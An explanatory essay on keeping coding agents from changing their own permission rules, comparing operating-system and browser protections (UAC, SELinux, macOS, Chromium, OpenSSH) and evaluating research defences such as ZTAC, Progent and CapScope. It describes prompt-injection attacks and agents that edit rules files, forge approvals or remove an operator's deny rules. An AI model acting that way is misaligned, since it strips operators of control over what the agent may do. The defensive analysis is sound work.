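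Recording who wrote each rule doesn't solve this problem. The sandbox blocks `archive/` because the folder isn't on its list of allowed folders, so there is no deny rule to record as the operator's. Anyone who adds the folder to the list removes the limit for everyone. The harness must refuse the addition, or the sandbox must read its list from a place that whoever answers permission requests cannot change.

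| Change the service requests | No record of authors | Authors recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule that denies network access | Accept | Accept |
| Remove its own rule against deleting files | Refuse | Accept |
| Remove the operator's rule about `passwords.txt` | Refuse | Refuse |
| Add an allow rule for `archive/`, which the sandbox also reads | Refuse | Refuse |

Harrison and colleagues' matrix contains only permissions, so a right can leak only when a command adds something. Removing a deny rule can also grant access, so a designer whose policy includes deny rules can't judge a change by whether it adds or removes a rule. The order in which a harness applies its rules also matters. A new allow rule can't override a denial if deny rules always take precedence, but it might if the newest rule does.

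A harness that doesn't record authors can accept slightly more changes if it compares the rules with each other. For example, it could accept the removal of a deny rule for one file if another rule denies the whole folder. An exact comparison is quick when the patterns use only one kind of wildcard, a symbol that stands for other text. With two or more kinds, the problem is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking authors' names avoids the comparison.

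### The test on thirteen designs

Fei and colleagues tested whether their theory could predict how existing software behaves. They read the source code of fourteen agent programs and excluded five in which only the operator can answer prompts. From the other nine, they took the designs in which another party can change data that later permission decisions depend on. They added Progent, a research system for limiting what agents may do, for a total of thirteen designs in ten systems.

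For each design, the researchers predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive, based on what another party may change, how each check combines the rules that match an action, and whether the system records authors. They ran nine designs, each on two releases and with a script in place of the model, and checked the other four against the source code or a description of the policy. All thirteen predictions held. The researchers had recorded five of them, along with the standard for success, before the first run.

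The predictions classed five designs as safe, seven as unsafe, and one as safe in its permission check but not in its sandbox, so always guessing "unsafe" would not have produced the same result. The five predictions made in advance are the strongest evidence because the researchers could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

The test examined whether a few facts about a design are enough to apply the bounds correctly to real software. It could not have disproved the bounds themselves, which are mathematical results. Reading the source code to establish those facts can also reveal much of the outcome, which makes thirteen correct predictions less surprising. The work is a preprint, and the same team developed the theory, chose the designs and ran the tests. The designs came from systems where someone other than the operator can affect later decisions, so the share that failed is not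 an estimate for coding agents in general.

### A check on every rule change

Fei and colleagues propose a single check where the harness applies and stores changes that arrive with an answer. With no record of who wrote what, it refuses any change that could reduce what some check denies. It also refuses the rest of the answer, because running the command without the change would act on an answer nobody gave. Ordinary "always allow" answers still work, but rules that would widen the sandbox can last only for the session.

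The researchers compared seven versions of the check in 20,000 random runs on a model of a harness's settings. The four versions that followed the theory kept all the operator's restrictions. One version that protected only the permission check lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs, which supports accounting for every component that reads the rules. None of the versions took longer than 1.2 milliseconds.

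The repair should also cause little disruption. Fei and colleagues examined 2,227 plugins from a public marketplace and found only two that send rule changes, both of which would keep working. The survey didn't cover private tools, which may rely on such changes more often.

The repair doesn't cover an agent that edits its own rules file. Fei and colleagues exclude prompt injection that steers the model's own tool calls, reasoning that the operator's rules already decide which calls run. In the invented agent, those rules allow the harmful edit, so they give no protection. The bounds could still apply if the harness treated each such edit as a rule change requested by the model. But every change must go through the check, and programs started from the shell bypass the harness, so the operating system would have to stop those programs from writing to the file.

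## How did operating systems and browsers protect their own security settings?

Operating systems had to stop programs from rewriting their own restrictions long before coding agents existed. Someone still has to be able to change security settings, so the system must allow that person to do it without allowing every program to do it too. Five operating-system designs and one browser design handle this in different ways.

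| System | Who may change the setting | What other programs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unix passwords and sudo rules | The administrator, and users for their own passwords | Ask a small trusted program to make a permitted change |
| BSD securelevel | The administrator, who can only raise it until the next restart | Nothing without administrator rights |
| SELinux policy | Programs that the current policy allows to load a new one | Act within the policy |
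| Windows 7 User Account Control | An administrator, after a prompt | In the beta, lower the level without a prompt |
| macOS privacy permissions | The user, through a system prompt or the settings panel | Request a permission |
| Chromium preferences | The user, through the browser | Edit the file, though the browser may reset the value |

### Unix: a small program that edits the file

On a Unix system, an account called root can change almost any file. Only root can write to the file of encrypted passwords, but ordinary users need to change their own passwords. They do this with a program called `passwd`, which has a marker called the set-user-ID bit. A program with this marker runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, and root owns `passwd`. The program prompts for the user's current password and then changes only that user's entry.

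Like Tymshare's compiler, `passwd` runs for one user with another's authority. It is much safer than the compiler because it does very little and the user can't choose which file it writes to.

The program `sudo` lets chosen users run chosen commands as root. Its rules are in `/etc/sudoers`, which root owns, so permission to run one command doesn't include permission to change the rules. Administrators normally edit the file with `visudo`, which locks it and checks the syntax before installing the new version. `sudo` also refuses to use a rules file if the wrong account owns it or if every user can write to it.

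`sudo` also saves approval. After a user enters a password, it typically doesn't prompt for it again in the same terminal for a few minutes. An "always allow" answer in a coding agent, by contrast, can last for years.

This design depends on the small program being correct. In January 2021 the security company Qualys disclosed a memory error in `sudo` that let any local user become root, even users who had no rights under the rules. The error had been there for almost ten years.

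Careless rules can also defeat the design. If a rule lets a user run a text editor as root, the user can use it to change the rules file. In the earlier notation, U(P) contains only the editor, but E(P) contains everything root can do. `sudo` has a safer way to allow editing. It runs the editor with the user's own rights on a temporary copy of the file, then copies the result back.

### BSD: a level that only goes up

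The Unix design gives no protection against a program that has gained root's rights. In the 1990s, the BSD family of Unix systems added the securelevel, a number that determines which restrictions the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces even against root. In FreeBSD, from level 1 up, nobody can load new code into the kernel or remove the flags that make chosen files unchangeable. At level 3, nobody can change the firewall's rules either.

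Root can raise the level while the system is running but cannot lower it without a restart. This is like a harness that lets an agent add deny rules but never remove them. The system doesn't prompt for approval, so a tired administrator can't approve a change by mistake.

This protection is inconvenient because an administrator who wants to replace a protected file has to restart the machine and make the change before the level goes up again. Older graphical displays also needed direct access to hardware that the higher levels blocked, so the feature suited servers and firewalls better than desktop computers.

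The system also starts at a low security level every time and runs its start-up scripts before the level rises, so anyone who can edit those scripts can use them to run commands while the protection is off. The administrator therefore has to protect every file the system uses before then, which is hard for the same reason that listing all of a coding agent's permission settings is hard. A harness that fixed its rules for each session would have a similar gap if the agent could edit the file that the next session reads.

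### SELinux: a separate permission to load a policy

SELinux is a set of mandatory access controls for Linux that the US National Security Agency released in 2000. It is based on Flask, an earlier design by the agency and its research partners that separates access decisions from enforcement. A component called the security server holds the policy and decides whether a program with a given label may perform an action. Other components, such as the file system, query the server and enforce its decisions.

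The policy also covers the security server itself. A program needs the `compute_av` permission to request a decision from the server and the `load_policy` permission to give it a new policy. Turning enforcement off requires another permission. A database could therefore use SELinux's decisions to protect its own tables without being able to change the policy.

The policy files on disk have their own labels, and a program can edit them only if it has permission to write to files with those labels. An edited policy also has no effect until a program with permission to load it does so. Copilot's settings file lacked this second protection, because VS Code reloaded the file as soon as it changed.

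A program allowed to load a policy can load one that permits everything, so the protection depends on allowing very few programs to load policies. SELinux policies can include a switch that, once turned on, blocks policy loading until the next restart, much like BSD's securelevel.

SELinux helped desktop users less than it helped servers. A policy has to describe what each program legitimately does, which is hard for desktop programs because people use them in so many ways. In 2004 the Linux distribution Fedora tried a strict policy for the whole system, then adopted a "targeted" one that confined selected services and left programs started by a logged-in user mostly unconfined. SELinux could therefore stop a web server from changing the policy, but it did little to protect a user's settings from programs that user had started.

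### Windows: integrity levels and elevation

In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a way to protect important data from less trustworthy programs. Every program and file has an integrity level. Under Biba's strict policy, a low-integrity program may not write to a high-integrity file, and a high-integrity program may not read a low-integrity file, since bad data could make it act incorrectly. In a more permissive version, a program may read any file, but its level drops to that of the lowest-integrity file it has read.

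Windows Vista adopted the rule about writing but, by default, not the one about reading. Most of a user's programs run at medium integrity, and programs with administrative rights run at high integrity. Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that an ordinary program can't send simulated mouse or keyboard input to a high-integrity one or insert code into it. Vista also used these levels for a protected mode in Internet Explorer, which was meant to make it harder for malware that had infected the browser to change the account settings of the user running it.

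If a coding agent ran at a lower integrity level than its rules file, the operating system would block its edits to that file, whether they came from the editing tool or a shell command. The version of Biba's policy that lowers a program's level when it reads less trusted data would be too strict for most work. An agent that read a web page would drop to the page's level and could no longer edit the project's code.

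Vista also limited the rights of programs that an administrator started. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* explains that administrators previously got full access to all system resources automatically when they logged on. With User Account Control (UAC), an administrator's programs run with a standard user's rights until the administrator approves an "elevation" to full rights. The prompt appears on a separate screen that the system controls, so ordinary programs can't fake it.

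Russinovich says the main purpose of User Account Control in Windows was to get people to run with standard rights and developers to write software that needed only those rights. Many people thought its prompt was a defence against malicious software because it looked like one.

### The Windows 7 dispute

Windows Vista effectively offered a choice between a prompt for every privilege elevation and no prompts at all, and users complained about the number of prompts. The Windows 7 beta had four levels of prompting. At the new default level, Windows showed a prompt before other software changed the system, but not when the user changed Windows settings through components that Microsoft had signed.

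UAC's own level was one of those Windows settings. On January 30, 2009, Long Zheng pointed out on his blog, istartedsomething (2009), that a program could therefore turn UAC off without a prompt or any action by the user. He and another developer, Rafael Rivera, wrote a demonstration. It worked only in an administrator account, but that was the default, and Zheng assumed most home users had one.

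The exemption was reasonable for most settings, just as the invented agent's permission to edit workspace files was reasonable for most files. In both cases, nobody had made an exception for the setting that controlled the prompts. Zheng proposed that Windows should show a prompt before any change to the UAC level, whatever the current level was, and that the rest of the design should stay the same.

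Beta testers had already reported the problem. One of them commented under Zheng's post that nearly fifty others had confirmed his report, and that it was the highest-rated on Microsoft's Windows 7 feedback site. Microsoft had closed it as "by design".

Microsoft gave the same answer in its official response to Zheng's post. In early February, Microsoft's DeVaan gave a longer defence in *Update on UAC*. He argued that the reports did not describe a vulnerability, because they covered only what malicious software could do once it was running, not how it could reach a PC without the user's consent. Windows 7 and Internet Explorer 8 had other features to keep such software out.

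Readers replied that something would get past those features eventually. One compared the situation to having his son's friend over. He didn't need to know if the boy took a drink from the fridge, but he would want to know if the boy was removing the lock from the bedroom door.

DeVaan's distinction is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, but one could use it to excuse almost any weakness in a second line of defence. It also fits coding agents poorly. An operator installs the agent deliberately, and hostile text can reach it during ordinary work, so no earlier barrier normally keeps the danger out.

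DeVaan also said that UAC was not a security boundary, meaning that Microsoft did not guarantee it would hold against an attack. Clever malicious software would avoid actions that needed elevation. A reader who agreed with him added that most installers already ask for administrative rights. Once a user approves a malicious installer, it has all the rights it needs and does not need to turn UAC off.

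This is a good argument about installers, but Zheng's demonstration needed no elevation. The gap also worked against Microsoft's stated purpose for UAC. If any program could turn off the prompts, a developer could avoid them without rewriting the program to need fewer rights.

Microsoft's strongest evidence concerned prompt fatigue. It gave an early build of Windows 7 to two groups of ordinary users, one with the new default and the other with prompts for every elevation. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which lasted at most a day. Sessions with more than two prompts were about 3.6 times as likely under the stricter setting (1 in 6.7, compared with 1 in 24 under the new default). Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often malicious software infected their machines.

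These results support the new default, which many critics accepted anyway. They provide little evidence about a prompt for changing the UAC level, because most people would see that prompt at most once. The infection result is also weak evidence that the gap was harmless, because DeVaan doesn't give the group sizes or the number of infections, and few attackers would have written software to exploit a version of Windows that was not yet on sale.

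One reader made an argument that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. He compared UAC to a security badge at work. If someone has to show permission to go through a door once, it would be strange to let them change their badge to open that door permanently without showing any. The beta had this flaw, since it required a prompt for a single elevation but not for turning off all future prompts.

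Microsoft soon agreed to change UAC. Zheng wrote in a follow-up on istartedsomething (2009) that this took three hours, though the dates on readers' comments suggest it took somewhat longer. Technologizer reported the change under the headline *Microsoft Bows to Critics, Will Change Windows 7 UAC* (2009).

Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced two changes. The UAC settings panel would run at high integrity, so ordinary programs could no longer operate it, and Windows would ask for confirmation before the UAC level changed. Microsoft said it had already been working on the integrity change and that the confirmation was a response to the criticism.

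The two changes depend on each other. Without the confirmation, the user might never learn that the level had changed. Integrity levels matter because a confirmation gives little protection if the program requesting the change can answer it.

Microsoft now accepted that the UAC level was special, because lowering it could silently disable later warnings. It compared the level to a password, which a person can change only by entering the old one. It still called the exception an "inconsistency" in its model, although a rule can consistently treat changes to a policy differently from actions under it, and SELinux had already been built on such a rule.

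Microsoft stood by its other arguments. It repeated that if an attack begins with getting code to run on the machine, the later steps don't matter. It also warned people not to expect security that UAC didn't provide.

### What the Windows fix left open

UAC was still not a security boundary after the level was protected. At the default setting, many Windows components still gained administrative rights without a prompt, which Microsoft called auto-elevation. Russinovich acknowledged that other software could exploit this to gain the same rights. But he argued that legitimate developers were unlikely to make the deliberate effort this required, and that malicious software could also subvert elevations the user had approved. He therefore considered the default no less secure than the strictest setting.

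Microsoft originally wanted a real boundary between ordinary and elevated programs, but gave it up for usability and compatibility. Elevated programs use many of the same personal settings as ordinary ones, because users expect their settings to apply everywhere. An ordinary program can change those settings and so influence an elevated one. Similarly, the PHP setting in VS Code wasn't a permission setting, but it could still make the editor run a program.

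Microsoft refused a popular request, made since the Vista beta, to let users add programs to the auto-elevation list so that the ones they used every day would stop prompting them. Russinovich says that allowing this would have given developers less reason to fix their software. Letting only administrators change the list wouldn't have helped, because an installer typically gets administrative rights once and could use them to add its own program.

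Developers of coding agents made the opposite choice when they introduced saved approvals. Microsoft's worry applies to these agents too, because a command that the operator approves once may be able to write a permanent rule.

Windows also reduced prompts without approving anything automatically. Windows XP required administrative rights even to look at the time zone, because it treated the time zone like the clock. The clock matters for security, while the time zone only affects how the time is displayed. Vista separated the two and let standard users change the time zone. A harness can likewise divide a broad action into parts and ask only about the risky ones.

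In 2024 Microsoft announced Administrator Protection, a more thorough separation for Windows 11. Elevated programs run under a separate account that the system manages. This account has its own personal settings, which addresses the weakness that shared settings had caused in the earlier design. Windows also no longer elevates programs automatically.

### macOS: a database that only the system writes

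macOS asks the user before a program can use the camera, read the address book or control other programs. It stores the answers in databases, and a background service consults them when a program later tries to do one of these things. The service saves the user's answer itself, so the program asking for permission never needs to write to the database. A coding agent's harness does much the same when it saves an approval.

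For several years, however, a program running as root could edit the main database directly. In 2016 Mac users discovered that Dropbox, a file-sharing program, had used an administrator's password to add itself to the list of programs allowed to control the computer, without asking for this permission in the usual way. Dropbox said it needed the access for features such as its integration with Microsoft Office.

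Dropbox was a legitimate program trying to make its own features work. In that respect, the case is more like Claude Code's removal of Bosch's deny rules than like an attack. The user had entered a password to install the software, but that doesn't show that they agreed to this particular permission.

Later that year, macOS Sierra extended System Integrity Protection to the main database. The protection stops even root from changing protected files, and a user can turn it off only after restarting the Mac into recovery mode. Apple later restricted access to users' personal permission databases too. Programs can still reset permissions with the `tccutil` command, which makes macOS prompt the user again, but the command can't grant a permission.

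Protecting the database file was not enough. In January 2022, Microsoft's security researchers described a flaw in Apple's permission service that Apple had already fixed. The service looked for a user's database in that user's home folder, but a program could change which folder was set as the home folder. The service would then read a database supplied by the program and ignore the real one, which was still intact. The setting that determined where the service looked therefore needed protection too.

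### Chromium: a tag in a file anyone can edit

Chromium, the open-source browser that underlies Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave, keeps settings such as the homepage and the list of installed extensions in the user's home folder. Until 2012, other programs could silently install an extension by editing those settings, and unwanted software often did.

Google left the settings file where it was and added integrity tags. According to *HMAC and “Secure Preferences”*, by Picazo-Sanchez, Schneider and Sabelfeld, Chromium computes a tag for each protected setting from the setting's value and a key, and another tag for the whole set. When the browser starts, it recomputes the tags, and if one doesn't match, it restores the default value. A program that changed a setting without knowing the key could not produce the right tag.

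The tag protects the settings only if the key stays secret, but the browser needs the key to check its own settings. Chromium kept the key in a file that came with the browser. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues checked Chrome on 100 computers running Windows, macOS or Linux and found the same key on all of them. They then wrote a program that could change protected settings in Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave as if it were the browser.

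A random key for each computer would have been better but would not have solved the problem. The browser runs under the user's account, so it has to store the key where that account can access it, and the user's other programs normally can too. A harness that signed its own rules file would have the same problem if the agent could run commands under the operator's account.

A tag also can't recover a deleted setting. Chromium test code from 2014 checks that the browser detects a missing homepage setting but doesn't restore it, because the old value is gone. Losing a homepage setting does little harm, but deleting a deny rule is one of the most harmful edits to a coding agent's settings. A harness that detected the deletion would therefore need a safe copy of the rules or a strict default to fall back on.

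The tags made tampering harder for careless software. Google has since added an encrypted tag, which Chromium (2025) stores by default alongside the original. Comments in Chromium's code describe the new tag as "OS-encrypted", which suggests that the operating system now protects the key. The new tag helps only to the extent that the operating system can distinguish the browser from other programs that make the same request.

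With Chrome 144, Google extended the protection to company-managed browsers on Windows. The older tags had not worked there, because they often caused mistaken resets for employees whose profiles moved between computers.

The tags never covered all the important settings. Somé and Durumeric (2025) found in *User Profiles* that Chromium, Firefox and Safari all stored websites' permissions to use devices such as the camera without any integrity protection. A program that could write to the user's home folder could therefore give a website access to the camera. Google had designed the tags to stop unwanted extensions and search engines, which may explain why they didn't cover these more sensitive permissions.

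Websites previously could not write to these files. Chromium browsers now let a website read and change files in a folder the user selects, and Somé and Durumeric used this feature to attack browser profiles from a web page. As with agents in code editors, a new feature gave a program access to the settings that govern it.

Chromium blocks a list of sensitive folders from this feature, but the *Chrome Security FAQ* says gaps in the list aren't security bugs. It describes the list as an extra precaution and notes that the user has to choose the folder. A developer who opens a project in a coding agent also chooses a folder, usually without thinking about which of its files hold permissions.

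### A user's programs have the user's rights

The settings best protected from a user's own programs are those that only a more privileged authority can change, such as root, the kernel or a protected system service. Chromium had no such authority to rely on. Its FAQ says that no application can defend against software running with the user's privileges, because that software can change the application's files and settings or replace the application.

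On this view, an outside program that adds a malicious extension to a user's browser profile has not exploited a flaw in Chromium, and Chromium says so explicitly. Some of the browser makers that Somé and Durumeric contacted agreed and said that protecting files was the operating system's job. Others suggested ways to protect the profiles. Somé and Durumeric want browsers to encrypt profiles so that other programs can't read or change parts of them, and they also want operating systems to check which signed program is managing an application's data.

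An application can make tampering harder, as Chromium did, but only the operating system can reliably block another program's writes. For a long time, desktop systems generally didn't block such writes, because they separated users from each other and treated any program a user started as acting for that user. Phone systems also separated apps from each other. Android, for example, normally gives each app its own account, so one app can't edit another's private settings even though the same person uses both.

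Desktop systems can't easily copy this, because people expect their programs to work on the same files. A text editor, a compiler and a version-control program all need to open the same project. Programs got the same broad access to personal settings, and letting only root change any of them would mean asking for an administrator's password whenever someone changed a font.

According to Chromium's FAQ, users getting around their employer's browser policies on their own machines is not considered a security bug on most operating systems. It may be considered one on ChromeOS, because the browser and the operating system are closely integrated.

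## What would a sound design separate?

In a sound design, only a small trusted program could change the permission rules, and the agent could only send it requests. Network services such as OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, needed a similar arrangement long before coding agents did, because they held powerful rights while processing data from strangers.

### How OpenSSH split a privileged program

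The OpenSSH server needs root privileges throughout a session, for instance to sign data with the machine's private key and to open terminals for users. It also processes data from people who haven't logged in yet. A programming error in the code that handles this data could therefore give a stranger control of the whole machine.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes privilege separation, which splits a program so that a small trusted part holds the privileges and the rest must go through it for anything that needs them. In OpenSSH, the trusted part is called the monitor, and a second process without special rights handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, this second process runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder, so an attacker who takes control of it gains little.

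The unprivileged process can send the monitor only the requests in a fixed table, and the valid requests change as the login proceeds. At first the process can request only a signature and the numbers used to set up encryption. After that it may only check a user name, and then it may try to log the user in. If it sends a request that isn't valid at that stage, the monitor shuts down. The monitor signs the data itself and sends back the signature, so no request returns the private key.

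After the split, 75 per cent of OpenSSH's own code ran without privileges, or 67.7 per cent counting the outside libraries it uses. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Logging in took less than a hundredth of a second longer.

"Preventing Privilege Escalation" estimates that after OpenSSH is split into privileged and unprivileged parts, two-thirds of programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The better evidence is its list of real flaws that the split would have contained, including one in a compression library and some that were unknown when the new code was written. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

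After login, OpenSSH's unprivileged process gets all the rights of the user who logged in, so it can change any of that user's files. A coding agent normally starts with the developer's rights, so copying OpenSSH exactly would protect the machine from the agent but still let it change the operator's rules. Changing the rules has to be a separate privilege that the operator has and the agent lacks.

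Saltzer and Schroeder use "separation of privilege" for a lock that needs two keys, which different people or programs can hold, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Despite the similar name, this differs from OpenSSH's privilege separation, in which the monitor can act alone. A company could use both ideas by keeping the rules away from the agent and requiring a developer and an administrator to agree before anyone loosens them.

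### Five separations in a coding agent

The permission rules should be stored where nothing the agent runs can write to them, including its edit tool, its shell commands and any programs those commands start. An account other than the agent's could own the rules file, or a sandbox could block writes to it. Moving the file to another folder isn't enough, as Bosch's session showed.

Signing the file doesn't protect it from an agent that can read the key. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) presents Rel(AI)Build, a tool that manages the files defining agents and their permissions. It puts a cryptographic stamp on its record of what it has installed so that accidental changes can be detected. Madatha acknowledges that a hostile program running as the same user could read the default key and forge the stamp. Chromium's settings tags had the same weakness.

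The process that decides on requests should also be separate from the programs that run tools. If a shell command can alter or replace the program that checks commands, protecting the rules file achieves little. A separate process can also be small enough to verify, as Anderson required. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues for checks that don't use a language model to judge whether something looks dangerous.

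*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a prototype called ZTAC that applies this separation strictly. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't open project files, start other programs or use the network. To do any of these, it sends a signed request to the broker, a program outside the sandbox that checks the request and carries it out. When Commey removed the sandbox but kept the broker, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded. In one, the agent approved its own commit by editing the file of stored approvals.

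Enforcement has to cover shell commands and the processes they start as well as the edit tool. ZTAC's broker checks direct requests against a policy and translates the same policy into an operating-system sandbox for each program it starts. In another test, Commey removed the policy's file rules from these sandboxes but still confined the programs to the workspace. Seven more attacks succeeded, and three of them planted files that a developer's own tools would run later. A sandbox around the workspace therefore isn't enough if some of the permission state is inside the workspace.

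Human approval needs a channel that the agent can't operate, like the corrected Windows 7 settings panel. The agent also must not write the approval prompt, because a reviewer who reads the agent's description of a change may approve something different from what happens. ZTAC's broker works out which file a request would really reach and shows the reviewer that file's name. If the agent asks for `config.txt`, and that name is a link to a file of passwords, the reviewer sees the password file's name.

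ZTAC also shows the agent's stated reason for the request, and Commey concedes that this text could persuade a reviewer to approve something harmful. A stricter design would leave the reason out, or at least show it separately and label it as the model's words.

Each saved approval should cover one command in one project, rather than every command that begins with the same word. It should include a record of who wrote it, for the reasons Fei and colleagues give. It should also have an expiry date, to limit the damage if the operator forgot the approval or gave it by mistake.

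In ZTAC, each approval covers one operation, works once and expires after ten minutes. It is also tied to the specific object involved. Commey added this precaution after finding that, in an earlier version, an approval to read one file still worked after the name in the request had come to refer to another. Single-use approvals suit a commit, but an operator would soon tire of granting them for a test command that the agent runs forty times a day. A rule that lasts until the end of the task would be a reasonable compromise for that command.

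### One settings change, step by step

Suppose the invented agent has all five separations. Its operator has set a rule denying `git push` but now writes, "The fix looks good, you should be able to push it." The model takes this as a request to change the rule.

1. The model makes a tool call that proposes replacing the deny rule for pushing with an ask rule. The call changes nothing by itself.
2. The decision process checks that the proposal has a valid form. It reads the current rule from its own store and works out that the change would loosen a restriction, so the operator has to decide.
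3. It opens a prompt outside the agent's control. The prompt gives the project's name and says that pushing is now refused, that after the change each push would need approval, and that the new rule would expire at the end of the day. All the text comes from the stored rules and fixed templates.
4. The operator accepts or refuses, using a password, a fingerprint or some other input that the agent can't imitate.
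5. If the operator accepts, the decision process checks that the rules haven't changed in the meantime. It then writes the new rule and records who proposed it, who approved it and when it expires.
6. The model receives a short message with the result. When it proposes the push, the harness prompts the operator again, because the new rule requires approval.

If the model tried to edit the rules file directly, the decision process would reject the call. If it used a shell command, or put the edit in a test, the operating system would block the write.

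This would have helped in Bosch's session, where the agent interpreted an ambiguous message and its interpretation took effect immediately. Under this design, the agent turns its interpretation into a specific proposal, and the harness acts on the operator's answer to that proposal instead of on the chat. If the model guesses wrong, the operator has to answer one unnecessary prompt.

Some changes need no prompt under this design. If the model had proposed a new deny rule, the decision process could have applied it immediately.

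### Sorting policy changes automatically

A harness needs a reliable way to tell whether a change loosens or tightens an agent's permissions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the research system that Fei and colleagues included in their tests, uses policies that list the tool calls an agent may make, with conditions on their arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. To tell whether a policy change loosens or tightens permissions, it uses a solver, a program that can determine whether one logical formula follows from another.

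Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Progent applies narrowings automatically. It treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. A language model writes the first policy, which allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes an expansion that would let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posting only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes allowing the agent to forward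 the inbox, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

This check, like Fei and colleagues' stricter test, keeps E(P) equal to U(P) as far as the rules can express it, provided the harness applies the check to every change made without a human. But the solver compares only tool names and arguments, so it can't detect that editing the tests changes what an approved test command does.

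Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

These figures are weak evidence about the approval step, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to accept every expansion automatically, to represent the worst case of a user who approves everything. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw any hostile text. With that policy alone, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with none when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

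*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because its automatic updates depend on how developers prompt the model. The solver addresses part of the second criticism, since a badly prompted model still can't expand the policy without approval. It doesn't help if the initial policy is too broad, because any narrower version may still be too broad.

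### Fixing the limits before the agent reads anything

A harness can also set the outer limits of an agent's permissions before the agent sees any text that might be hostile. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this for coding agents. Before the session begins, a model reads the user's request and the project's file names, but not the files' contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and stores it outside the conversation as the fixed maximum for the session.

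CapScope also divides work among several agents and gives each one only part of that maximum. For example, the agent that runs the tests can't edit source code. If the test output contains an injected instruction to change a file, that agent doesn't have permission to carry it out. CapScope can ask the user for an extra permission during the session, and the model can't approve its own request. Bouras and colleagues turned this feature off when they evaluated CapScope.

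The CapScope evaluation used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and put an injected instruction in one of five places, such as a README file or the test output. The instruction asked for something that could be normal in another task, such as running one of the project's own utilities. The evaluation compared CapScope with three alternatives, with 75 runs of each.

| Rules in force | Runs in which the injected action took place | Successful repairs | Average time |
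|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like ordinary work. Even a policy written for the task let 33 of them through, because each agent had every permission that any of the agents needed.

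CapScope's check accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it, because the model never proposed the injected action in 41 of CapScope's 75 runs. The model did propose it in the other 34, and the check stopped it completely in 31 of those. The average time more than doubled, partly because the model often repeated a blocked call. In two runs the repair failed because the prediction did not include a permission the agent needed.

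This test is only indirect evidence about agents that edit their own rules. Bouras and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change the stored permissions, so they rely on the first separation without testing it. They acknowledge that an allowed command can run untrusted project code, and say that a sandbox is still necessary. The test used one model and small repairs, so it doesn't show how often the prediction would fail in a large project.

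Rel(AI)Build sets limits even earlier, when someone installs an agent's definition. It assigns each agent to one of five tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, and blocks the installation if the definition lists tools that the agent's tier doesn't allow. Madatha reports that the checks caught deliberate violations but has not yet studied how Rel(AI)Build affects developers' work.

A check at installation can catch a careless definition, but it can't stop the agent from changing a file afterwards. Madatha leaves enforcement during the session largely to each harness, and harnesses differ in how much they enforce. Rel(AI)Build adds a command check that runs during the session, but it turns that check on through settings files such as `.claude/settings.json`. Those files are part of the permission state, so an agent that can edit them could turn the check off.

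Madatha's survey of public code suggests that few people now set such limits. Under 1 per cent of 6,145 agent configuration files declared any permissions. Madatha warns that the program that detected these declarations was fragile, and it found only 31 genuine ones. People may also keep their permissions in files the survey didn't count.

### The most direct test

Commey's evaluation of ZTAC comes closest to addressing agents that change their own permissions. Commey assumes an attacker already controls the agent completely, and the 74 attacks include attempts to forge an approval, add an agent hook or change the editor's tasks. Commey ran them against several designs and also tried 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows.

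| Design | Successful attacks (of 74) | Completed operations (of 46) | Completed workflows (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without the agent's own sandbox | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks outright and held 14 for a human reviewer, so its result depends partly on the reviewer rejecting them. The suite includes copies of ten attacks that researchers had disclosed against real coding agents. ZTAC blocked seven of these and held three, while the list with a command sandbox failed to stop six.

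Commey designed both the system and the attacks, used one small Python project, and ran scripts instead of a real coding agent. The command sandbox in the table imitates those in current products but isn't one of them. The differences between designs are still large, and Commey explains them by removing one defence at a time. Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC while testing it. Seven came from the kind of mistake ZTAC was meant to prevent, in which a check approves a name and the system then acts on something else. ZTAC's trusted part has only about 3,200 lines of code, excluding outside libraries, so these flaws show that even a small trusted program needs testing against attacks.

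### Is separation practical?

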